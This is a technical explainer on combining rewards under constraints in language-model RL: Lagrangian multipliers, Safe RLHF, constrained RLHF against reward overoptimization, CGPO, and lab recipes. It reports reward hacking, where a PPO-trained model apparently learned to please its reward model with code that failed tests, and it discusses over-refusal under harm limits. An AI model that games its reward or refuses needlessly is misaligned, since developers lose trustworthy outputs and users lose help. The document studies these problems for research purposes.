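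Szepesvári's example has a left state and a right state. On the right, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 on both rewards. On the left, it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. Suppose that only the first step counts (a discount factor of zero), that the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, and that the second reward must average at least 0. If the agent stays left with probability p, the averages are

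J₀ = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p

J₁ = −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.8p − 0.6

The limit requires p to be at least 0.75. The first reward falls as p rises, so the best policy stays left with probability 0.75 and averages 0.4 on the first reward. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit always stays left and averages 0.2.

The answer depends on where the agent starts. If it started on the left 90% of the time, it would have to stay there with probability 0.89, and the old policy would average −0.125 on the second reward. For a language model, the starting states are the prompts. A model that barely meets a limit on the training prompts may fail to meet it when users send a different mix of prompts.

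### The Lagrangian

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J₀(π) + λ ( J₁(π) − θ ), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and its role can be understood as a game. One player chooses the policy to maximize L, and the other chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy violates the limit, the second player can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest they can make L is J₀(π). The first player should therefore choose the best policy that meets the limit.

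For a fixed λ, the threshold adds only a constant, so maximizing L is the same as training on the weighted sum r₀ + λ r₁. It is tempting to conclude that a developer could work out the right λ once and then train on that sum. In the example,

L = 1 − 0.6λ + 0.8p(λ − 1)

If λ is below 1, the best policy never stays left, and if λ is above 1, it always does. The optimal multiplier, at which the highest attainable L is as low as possible, is exactly 1. There the term with p vanishes:

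| Probability of staying left | First reward | Second reward | Sum with λ = 1 | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |

Every policy ties, including those that violate the limit, just as A and B tie at equal weights. No fixed sum therefore singles out the right policy. Szepesvári calls the mistaken conclusion that one does the scalarization fallacy.

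Training can still find the answer if the multiplier keeps moving. After each policy update, the algorithm sets

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( θ − J₁(π) ) )

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit and falls when the policy exceeds it. The policy meanwhile trains on r₀ + λ r₁ with the current λ.

The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates matters. Szepesvári simulated a tiny problem with two actions, in which the agent had to choose the less rewarding action at least half the time. When the multiplier was updated faster, the policy settled at choosing that action half the time, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy was updated faster, it kept jumping between never and always choosing it, because the policy adapted fully to each value of the multiplier before the multiplier had moved far. As of 2020, almost all the learning papers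 that used two speeds updated the multiplier more slowly.

The case for a fast multiplier rests on an informal argument and this simulation, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis. Common remedies for the oscillation include averaging over the course of training and adding a small extra penalty for violations. Training was also highly unstable in robotics experiments at DeepMind, where robots had to reach a set success rate with as little energy as possible, so the team normalized the multipliers.

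### When a fixed sum is enough

Language model training usually includes a KL penalty, and this removes the tie. Let F(π) = J₀(π) − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ), averaged over prompts, and suppose we want the policy with the highest F among those with J₁(π) ≥ θ. Suppose too that the limit is strictly feasible, meaning that some policy exceeds the threshold using only responses that the starting policy sometimes writes. Three steps show that a fixed sum has the same optimum:

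1. The average J₁ is linear in the policy's probabilities, and F is concave. A standard theorem of convex optimization then guarantees a finite λ* ≥ 0 for which the best policy under the limit also maximizes F(π) + λ* ( J₁(π) − θ ).
2. Apart from a constant, this is the objective for training on r₀ + λ* r₁ with the KL penalty. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives exactly one best policy.
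3. That policy must therefore be the best policy under the limit.

Conversely, the best policy for any fixed sum with λ ≥ 0 also has the highest F among policies that meet a threshold on r₁, if the threshold is set to that best policy's own average on r₁. Another policy that met this threshold with a higher F would also have a higher sum, which is impossible.

In the two-state example, suppose the starting policy stays left half the time and β is 0.1. The required multiplier is then 1.11 instead of 1. On the left, staying earns a combined reward of 0 and moving earns 1 − 1.11 = −0.11. The only optimal policy therefore stays with odds of e^(0.11/0.1), or about 3 to 1, which is the probability of 0.75 that the limit requires.

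Under these conditions, limits and weights thus reach the same policies, but the developer sets a limit instead of a weight. The next table returns to the coding example. Training maximizes the learned score with β = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes A, B and C equally often, subject to a limit on the average share of tests passed.

| Threshold on tests passed | Multiplier that gives the same policy | Average learned score |
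|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 0.09 |

A developer who wants 70% of tests passed can set that as the threshold. To get the same policy from a weighted sum, they would have to find the multiplier 1.09, and raising it only to 1.24 would give 90%. With β = 0.01, all five multipliers would lie between 0.97 and 1.03. Evenly spaced thresholds also give evenly spaced results, unlike the evenly spaced weights.

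The multiplier is still useful because it measures how much F falls as the limit tightens. At a threshold of 0.9, requiring one more percentage point of tests passed lowers F by about 0.012. A developer who sees a high multiplier at the end of training knows that relaxing the limit slightly would raise F substantially, and might decide to do so.

The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, which is harmless in a weighted sum but matters for a limit. Adding 5 to every learned score can make a policy meet a minimum score that it previously violated. A threshold on a learned reward therefore needs to be set relative to a reference, such as the current model's average score on the same prompts.

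The equivalence fails if the limit is feasible but not strictly feasible, meaning that a policy can meet it but none can exceed it. A required pass rate of 100% is one such limit. Any finite multiplier leaves some probability on the failing responses that the starting policy produces, so a policy trained on the fixed sum gets close to 100% without reaching it.

The Lagrangian method can also fail if the model can't mix responses freely, or if the options are a fixed list. With a threshold of 0.4 on single answers, the constrained winner is C, with a learned score of 0.4. The Lagrangian scores A at 0.6λ, B at 1 − 0.4λ and C at 0.4. At the optimal multiplier of 1, A and B tie at 0.6 and C still loses. This fits Ehrgott's finding that Lagrangian duality doesn't remedy the drawbacks of these methods for whole-number problems. Elastic constraints, which also penalize missing a threshold, can find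 every Pareto-optimal option without the heavy computation that rigid constraints require. They were tested on airline crew scheduling.

### Averages and single responses

A limit on an average lets good outcomes offset bad ones. In the two-state example, the best policy earns −1 on the second reward in 20% of runs. The 20% of runs that start on the right earn 1 and bring the average back to the threshold of 0. A model required to pass 95% of the time may fail on one response in twenty, and all the failures may come from one kind of prompt.

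Like a weighted sum, a limit on averages also ignores whether the same response is both correct and liked. Policies P and Q from the discussion of gates were each correct half the time and liked half the time, but only P's responses were ever both. If the developer requires a pass rate of 50% and maximizes the average learned reward, P and Q tie. To separate them, the developer has to change the reward, for example by maximizing the product r_v r_p. A limit can then stop the product from favouring a less accurate policy. For example, a required pass rate of 80% rules out the policy that won under the gate despite passing only 40% of the time.

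A developer can turn a limit on an average into a ban by scoring each response that falls short −1 and every other response 0, then requiring an average of at least 0. The average meets that requirement only if no response falls short. Szepesvári mentions a similar method for forbidding an agent to enter certain states. When a language model samples its responses, every response normally has at least a tiny probability, so the model can only come close to satisfying such a ban.

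A threshold of −0.01 is more realistic and allows 1% of responses to fall short. These failures may still be concentrated in one type of task. Separate limits for each type, such as medical questions or code, would prevent that, but each limit needs its own multiplier. The DeepMind robotics team set limits for many starting states at once and trained a neural network to predict the multiplier for each state.

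Another solution is a filter that corrects each action before it takes effect. The filter then provides the guarantee, so training can focus on the other reward. For a language model, this works only if the check is available when people use the model. A system can run unit tests before it returns a program, but it can't compare an answer with a known solution that exists only in the training data.

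### Rankings that no single reward gives

The equivalence between limits and weights concerns the best policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use a stricter standard. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a single reward expresses the task only if ranking the policies by average reward gives the same order. They prove that a single reward can express a task based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the task's ranking. The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi on combining the preferences of several people.

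A limit gives a ranking with a break in it. Policies below the threshold rank by the limited reward, policies that meet it rank by the other reward, and every policy in the second group beats every policy in the first. Take a required pass rate of 80% and these four policies:

| Policy | Pass rate | Average learned score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.1 | Best |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | Second |
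| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | Third |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | Worst |

For policy 3 to beat policy 4 in a weighted sum, the check needs more than 10 times the weight of the learned reward. For policy 1 to beat policy 2, the check needs less than twice the weight, so no weights give this ranking. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward gives the same ranking as a limit unless no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or both rewards rank all policies identically. Except in special cases, no single reward can rank policies by the lowest of several average rewards or by how many thresholds they meet, either.

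For any deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal, so the problem would be almost trivial if the desired policy only had to be optimal. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the order of the other policies matters too. In the two-state example with a KL penalty and the multiplier fixed at 1.11, a policy that stays left with probability 0.70 breaks the limit but gets a total of 0.389, while one that stays with probability 0.95 meets the limit and gets 0.378. A developer who stops training early, or picks the checkpoint with the highest total, may therefore end up with a model that breaks the limit.

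The paper covers two other kinds of task. In the first, the developer is averse to risk and prefers a reliable score of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. For agents that collect rewards over many steps, Skalse and Abate prove that no reward can express the standard forms of risk aversion when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Their proof includes all conceivable sequences of states and actions, and they mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where an agent that reaches the end of a branch stays there and earns nothing more. Writing a single response fits this exception, since each token leads to a new text and no reward follows once the response is complete. A developer can therefore take the square root of each score before training, which makes the reliable 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average.

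The other kind of task depends on what an agent could do, for example "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a developer could list the states with no way back and penalize them. But no single reward works in every environment, because a state may be a dead end in one and not in another. Limits on ordinary rewards have the same problem, since the developer still has to know which states to penalize.

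## Training language models under constraints

Language model training had a moving multiplier before anyone put one on a reward. Many developers adjust β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, with a rule that dates from 2019. They choose a target for the KL divergence and, after each batch, compute

e = ( KL − target ) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β ( 1 + η e )

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy is further from its starting point than the target and shrinks when it is closer. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that β then acts as the Lagrange multiplier of a limit on the KL divergence. Theirs was one of two papers in October 2023 that put such limits on the rewards themselves.

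### Where a reward stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to raise each reward only until overoptimization begins. They use the term "proxy point" for the score at which true quality peaks.

In their experiment, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, read five lines of a conversation and wrote the next one. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday human dialogues. One reward was METEOR, a formula that compares the wording of the model's line with that of the real next line. The other came from a classifier trained to sort lines by intent, such as informing or asking. This reward was 1 if the model's line had the same intent as the human one and 0 otherwise. Only the intent reward was learned, and its classifier was not trained on preferences.

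Human ratings were too expensive, so the team averaged six other automatic metrics and treated the result as true quality. Three of these compare the wording with the reference, and the other three measure variety and length. The team chose metrics that rise and then fall as the two rewards increase, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for overoptimization in a case where overoptimization was sure to occur.

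To find the proxy points, the team trained on each reward alone, five times, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell in both cases. The two peaks are not the best pair of thresholds, however, because the rewards affect quality together. Suppose that true quality depends on two scores x and y as

Q = 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy

where the last term stands for a flaw that both rewards encourage, such as excessive length. If training on x alone leaves y at 0, quality peaks at x = 1, and the same holds for y. Setting both thresholds to 1 gives a quality of 1, but the best pair is (2/3, 2/3), with a quality of 4/3. Correlation during training shifts the separate peaks as well. If y rises by half a point for each point of x, quality peaks at x = 0.86.

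The team therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, a combination that no single run had reached. Training with these values as thresholds gave better results than training with the peaks found for each score separately.

### Four methods and a tuned sum

The team compared an ordinary weighted sum with four other ways of using the proxy points. All five methods used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

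| Method | What it maximizes | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fixed sum of the two rewards | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to both proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| All-PPO | Fixed sum of the two rewards | Each at most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each exactly at its proxy point |

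In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, training follows a mix of three advantages:

( 2 − w₁ − w₂ ) A_KL + w₁ A₁ + w₂ A₂

A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the starting model, and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two rewards. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from the multipliers, which the team kept within a fixed range to keep training stable. The range is 0 to 1 in μ-PPO and −1 to 1 in ξ-PPO. If a reward exceeds its proxy point, ξ-PPO can give it a negative weight and push it back down.

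μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO drifted past the proxy point for intent, which its condition allows. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but did less well, and the team blames unstable multipliers.

The comparison with the weighted sum is fairer than most because the team used ten trial runs to choose the sum's weights, the same number used to find the proxy points. But the paper describes those trials as a search over reward weights only, and the model trained on the sum also had to keep its KL divergence near a target of 0.5. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had no such target, so part of their lead may come from moving a different distance from the starting model.

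The lead is also unlikely to come from policies that a fixed weighted sum cannot produce. μ-PPO keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model, subject to limits on average rewards. Under the conditions in the previous section, some fixed sum with a KL penalty has the same best policy. The same is true of ξ-PPO, except that a weight may have to be negative. The multipliers instead offer a way to find these weights during training.

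Constraints also make the result depend less on when training stops. The team had tuned everything for 128,000 training steps, then trained the weighted sum and ξ-PPO for three times as long. ξ-PPO held its quality better. A sum with fixed weights keeps rewarding higher scores after the proxy points, so the best weights depend on how long training lasts.

ξ-PPO is sensitive to the thresholds instead. With thresholds 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With thresholds 10% too high, the policy kept chasing scores it could not reach, ignored the KL term and ended up worse.

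A developer can find the thresholds only by measuring true quality, which requires human ratings or a substitute for them. The team reduced the work by searching for thresholds within a single run. Their method trains the model to a pair of thresholds, measures quality, and then picks a new pair. This worked well in a run twice the normal length, but the range of attainable pairs was small and the search started close to the initial model's scores.

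A threshold on an average score can't distinguish a policy that reaches it with familiar responses from one that reaches it with unfamiliar ones. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that reward caps and KL penalties both keep the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is still reliable. They checked each response for tokens that they estimated would never occur at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a stronger reference model on 75.9% of comparisons involving responses without such tokens, but on only 58.1% of those involving responses with them. Their method gives these tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the other scores unchanged.

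### A limit on harm

The other paper from October 2023, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), sets a limit on harmful content. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harm separately. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The workers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model R. The harm comparisons train a cost model C, which gives the more harmful response the higher score. A score fitted only to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so a limit on it would mean little. The safety labels solve this problem. For each response, the cost model's training loss includes the extra term

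−log σ( C ) if the response is unsafe, −log σ( −C ) if it is safe

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is 0. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses on every prompt, although the cost models got 4% to 15% of the safety labels wrong.

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every response. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average cost instead, so very safe responses can make up for harmful ones. After each policy update, the multiplier changes by

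λ ← λ exp( α λ ( average cost − limit ) )

where α is a step size. This keeps λ positive, but it makes a small multiplier slow to react. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 3 points above the limit, λ rises from 1 to about 1.13, but from 0.1 to only about 0.101. If a long safe period has driven λ down, the method responds slowly when the model becomes unsafe again.

The policy trains on

( R − λ C ) / ( 1 + λ ) − ( β / 2 ) KL

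so the weights on the two scores always add up to 1. If λ rises from 1 to 3, the weight on helpfulness falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while the KL penalty stays the same. In the plain Lagrangian, helpfulness and the KL penalty would keep their relative weight.

Starting from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, the team ran three rounds of labelling and training. It set the limit and the multiplier's settings by hand each time:

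| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

On the team's test prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.1% of Alpaca's responses as harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating for helpfulness was 364 points higher than Alpaca's, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 89% of direct comparisons.

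The limit was only one source of these gains. Each round also added new labels, and the second and third added prompts that researchers had written to break the current model. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately helped too. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but on only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness.

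### Safe RLHF and fixed weights

To isolate the effect of the moving multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained on fixed sums R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses with Alpaca's. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on the two measures.

Trying seven weights is a reasonable search, but the grid has a gap between 2 and 5. A more direct test would be to train again with ν fixed at the multiplier's final value. The runs also differed in more than the balance between the scores, because in the sum as the paper writes it, a larger ν makes the rewards larger relative to the KL penalty. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ to prevent this.

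The experiment does show the method's practical value. Safe RLHF got a good balance from one run in this round, while testing the seven fixed weights took seven runs. The developer still has to choose a limit, but a limit of 0, unlike a weight of 1.5, has a meaning before training starts.

### Does a limit on harm cause over-refusal?

Refusing is normally safe, so a method that limits harm might teach a model to refuse too often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that Safe RLHF often leads to harmless but unhelpful answers, but their own results suggest the opposite. They trained Mistral-7B with several methods and scored the resulting models with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Harmlessness in this table is the negative of the average cost.

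| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Trained on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| The paper's method, GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts. Safe RLHF improved helpfulness but left harmlessness almost unchanged, which a loose limit would explain. The model's average cost was already −1.78 before training, so it met a limit of 0 and the multiplier did not need to rise. If the team used that limit, as its description of Safe RLHF suggests, the method satisfied its constraint. With a limit of −3, as in the later rounds of the original work, the result might have been quite different.

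In principle, a limit should cause less over-refusal than a large fixed weight on harmlessness, because the multiplier falls once the model is safe enough. Dai and colleagues saw this in their third round, when training mostly preserved harmlessness and improved helpfulness. But if the limit is too strict, the model can easily meet it by refusing requests. A developer can guard against that by also limiting refusals of harmless requests.

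Later methods change what the limit applies to or when it takes effect. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that handle images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other methods. HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high statistical confidence, RAD limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO trains directly on labelled responses without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

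### Correctness as a condition

Both 2023 papers set limits on averages, while CGPO, a method from Meta, requires every response to pass its checks. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) states the problem as maximizing the average learned reward, subject to a 100% pass rate and a cap on the KL divergence. The checks include answer matching for mathematics, unit tests for code and scripts for instructions such as "answer in two paragraphs". Language models judge safety, factual accuracy and needless refusals.

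No finite multiplier can enforce a 100% pass rate exactly, as the previous section showed. CGPO's main variant, CRPG, avoids the multiplier by using a gated reward. It first compares the response's learned score with that of a baseline response ȳ to the same prompt:

c(x, y) = σ( r_p(x, y) − r_p(x, ȳ) )

This is the predicted probability that people prefer the response to the baseline. It is always between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of extreme scores and makes different prompts easier to compare. The reward is then

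R(x, y) = c(x, y) if the response passes every check, and 0 otherwise

Training multiplies each response's reward R by a factor that falls to 0 as the response becomes much more likely than it was under the starting model. It then subtracts the batch average from this product and makes the response more or less likely in proportion to the result.

This example ignores the KL factor and uses a batch of four responses, each with a baseline score of 1. Two responses are right, with learned scores of 2 and −1, and two are wrong, with learned scores of 6 and 3. The rewards are 0.73, 0.12, 0 and 0, which average 0.21, so the updates are proportional to 0.52, −0.09, −0.21 and −0.21. The calculation has no multiplier that training adjusts. The update makes the second right answer less likely because its reward is below average.

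Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG approaches full compliance, but they assume that the best policy under the gated reward always passes. This assumption holds if the model can treat each prompt separately and can give a passing response to each, because every passing response earns more than 0. A less flexible model may face the trade-off described earlier for gates, where a less accurate policy earns a higher average reward.

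### What produced CGPO's gains

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 70B on five tasks: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and code, engaging users, and handling harmful requests. They compared CGPO with PPO, which used a single reward model trained on all their preference data. The table gives percentages. CRRAFT, a second variant of CGPO, trains the model to imitate the passing response with the highest learned score.

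| Measure | Start | PPO | CGPO (CRPG) | CGPO (CRRAFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2, chat | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
| Arena-Hard, harder chat | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| HumanEval code, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 |
| HumanEval code, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 |
| MBPP code, no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 |
| MBPP code, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 |
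| Unsafe responses | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Needless refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The most striking result is that the PPO-trained model's success rate on code fell almost to zero when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, it solved about as many problems as before training, so it had probably not lost the ability to program. It may have learned to present its answers in a way that the reward model scored highly but that failed the tests, and the examples may have suppressed this habit.

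CGPO differs from the PPO baseline in several ways at once. It adds the checks and the comparison with a baseline response, uses three reward models instead of one, and has separate settings for each task. For example, it samples more responses per prompt and allows a larger KL divergence for mathematics and code than for chat.

To separate these causes, the team retrained CRPG without any checks and left everything else unchanged. Its success on code without examples dropped sharply after about 180 training steps, much as PPO's had. Scores on mathematics and on code with examples still rose, but by less than with the checks. The checks therefore prevented the collapse, which separate settings alone did not.

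The team reports this experiment only for mathematics and code, so it does not explain the chat results. The training algorithm clearly matters a great deal in chat, since CRPG and CRRAFT used the same checks and reward models but scored 25.9 and 43.2 on AlpacaEval-2. A third variant, CODPO, which trains on pairs of passing and failing responses, scored 18.1, below PPO.

None of the runs tests a weighted sum of the checks and the learned reward. PPO received no check results, so its reward model had to predict whether a program worked. A sum with a bounded learned part and a large enough weight on the check might have prevented the collapse. The experiment is good evidence for using checks but provides little evidence on whether a gate uses them better than a sum.

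CGPO also keeps some fixed weights, which the developer chooses and which it uses to add together the separate updates for each task. Those weights can still trade one task against another, as the last two rows of the table suggest. CRPG reduced needless refusals from 16% to 4%, but unsafe responses to adversarial prompts rose from 3% to 5%, even though passing a safety check was one of its conditions. CODPO had the opposite result, with 1% unsafe responses and 24% needless refusals.

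### Multipliers that do not settle

CGPO avoids multipliers partly because they are hard to tune. In one of Moskovitz and colleagues' runs of All-PPO, for example, the multipliers and the scores swung widely throughout training. Averaging over several runs can hide such swings. The team found that using less momentum in the multiplier updates helped, because momentum kept a weight high after the policy had met its threshold.

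The usual guarantees for this kind of training cover the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple game to explain the problem. In its smallest version, one player changes u to raise the product uv, and the other changes v to lower it. If both take steps of size a at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from the solution (0, 0) by √(1 + a²). With a = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds.

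A KL penalty damps the updates to the policy and the multiplier, but it may be too weak to make them settle. In Li and colleagues' second example, a model chooses between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the constraint allows it to write the first at most 30% of the time. The starting model already writes the first response 30% of the time and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, so the starting model is already the best policy. Yet ordinary updates with a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier oscillate and never settle.

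A short calculation shows when they would. Let d be a small error in the policy's log-odds and m a small error in the multiplier. With step sizes a for the policy and b for the multiplier, one round gives approximately

d ← d − a ( m + β d )

m ← m + 0.21 b d

where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the variance of the constrained reward. The errors can shrink only if 0.21b is less than β, so b must be below about 0.24. A slower multiplier would therefore have fixed the oscillation here. This differs from Szepesvári's example without a KL penalty, where a slow multiplier made the policy jump back and forth. A fixed weight of 1 would also solve the problem, with no oscillation at all.

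In this small case, the condition is strictest when the limit is 50%, where the variance is highest. Moskovitz and colleagues also saw the worst oscillation when thresholds were in the middle of a reward's range.

Li and colleagues stabilize training by predicting the next step. When they update the multiplier, they replace the current gradient g with 2g minus the previous gradient, so the multiplier starts to slow before the policy crosses the limit. They prove that a version that predicts the next step for both the policy and the multiplier converges to the best policy, or close to it when a network can only approximate that policy.

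They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their method met the safety limit and scored better on both models than ordinary updates did. But the team deliberately chose settings that make ordinary updates unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size was more than twelve times the largest value used there. The results therefore show that the method tolerates poor settings, but not that it beats a tuned weighted sum or ordinary updates with good settings. The scores also come from the same models that supplied the training rewards.

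### Finding the multiplier before training

If a fixed sum has the same best policy as a limit, a developer could look for the right multiplier first and train only once. Li and colleagues call methods of this kind one-shot. For a reward r₀ to maximize and a reward r₁ that must average at least θ, the multiplier is the value of λ that minimizes

g(λ) = β E_x[ log E_ref[ exp( ( r₀ + λ r₁ ) / β ) ] ] − λ θ

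where E_ref is an average over responses from the starting model. The slope of g at λ is the amount by which the best policy for that λ exceeds the threshold. The curve is convex, so a simple search finds its lowest point. In the coding example with β = 0.1, a developer who wants 70% of tests passed could sample answers from the starting model, score them and arrive at a multiplier of about 1.09 without training anything.

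The estimate can be inaccurate if the sample misses a high-scoring response. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. A sample of a few hundred responses would probably miss an excellent response that the starting model writes once in 10,000 tries. The trained network may also differ from the ideal policy in the formula, so the developer still has to measure whether the network meets the limit.

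Learned rewards add their own errors. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study training on a fixed set of comparisons. One learned reward is the objective, and the average of the other must reach a minimum. If the second reward model's scores are wrong by at most ε, a policy that appears to meet the minimum may miss it by up to ε. Their cautious method raises the minimum by ε and searches for the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval. Any solution it finds also meets the original minimum under the true reward, as long as the error bound holds.

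The bound on ε shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons but grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's parameters. In the paper's experiment, that size was about 116, at which the main bound allows an error of 232 points, while the required improvement was 0.24 points. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use there, and Latham and Moharrami say the experiment does not meet the assumptions of their theory.

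The experiment used about 74,000 pairs of responses from the Safe RLHF project. It maximized safety while requiring average helpfulness to rise at least 70% of the way from the starting policy's level to the best available. The method came within 0.001 points of the required helpfulness on the training pairs and met it on the test pairs, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. A language model supplied only the initial probabilities. The policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt, and the learned rewards used in the optimization also scored the results.

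*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO, 2025) sets minimum levels for secondary objectives but trains directly on comparisons between responses, without scoring each one. It reports that models with several billion parameters beat the baselines on every objective at once. If one of those baselines is a weighted sum with positive weights, the result shows only that training had not fully optimized the sum, as with the dynamic weights discussed earlier.

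## What AI labs report doing

DeepSeek, NVIDIA and several other AI developers have published how they use learned and verified rewards together. In most of their recipes, each response gets either a correctness check or a preference score, and the two signals are combined only by training the same network on both. When developers do sum rewards, it is mostly to add small ones, such as a reward for correct formatting.

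### Rewards that labs add together

DeepSeek has published one of the plainest sums. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report on its reasoning model, the company gives the reward for the last stage of reinforcement learning as

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

This looks like a verified reward added to a learned one, but the first two terms apply to different prompts. Mathematics, coding and logic problems get only rule-based rewards, while general prompts get a reward model's score. Sorted by prompt, the formula becomes

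reasoning prompt: accuracy + format + language

general prompt: reward model score + format + language

DeepSeek gives its accuracy and format rewards the same weight and adds a language reward directly. The format reward checks that the model puts its reasoning inside the required tags, and the language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

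Even this simple sum can score a wrong answer as high as a right one, or higher. If accuracy and format are each worth 0 or 1, a right answer without the tags ties on those two rewards with a wrong answer that has them. With the language reward included, a right answer without tags and with 30% of its words in the target language gets 1.3, while a wrong answer with tags and all its words in the target language gets 2. This matters mainly while the model is still learning the format. Once every response to a prompt has the tags, they all get the same format reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

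The reward for general prompts is a sum of learned and verified rewards, but the verified part covers only format and language. No response gets both a preference score and a correctness check.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, tried adding a reward model's score to a verified reward. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave 10 points for a verified correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Training worked better with this reward alone than with the reward model's score added, which appeared to introduce noise. The result depends on the relative scales of the two scores, so it is stronger evidence against that particular sum than against sums in general.

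JetBrains had a similar worry about its coding model Mellum 2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had a clear check that a program could run, so the company avoided training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The report gives this as a reason, not an experimental result, but it fits what happens under GRPO when every answer to a prompt is wrong and a small learned score determines the update.

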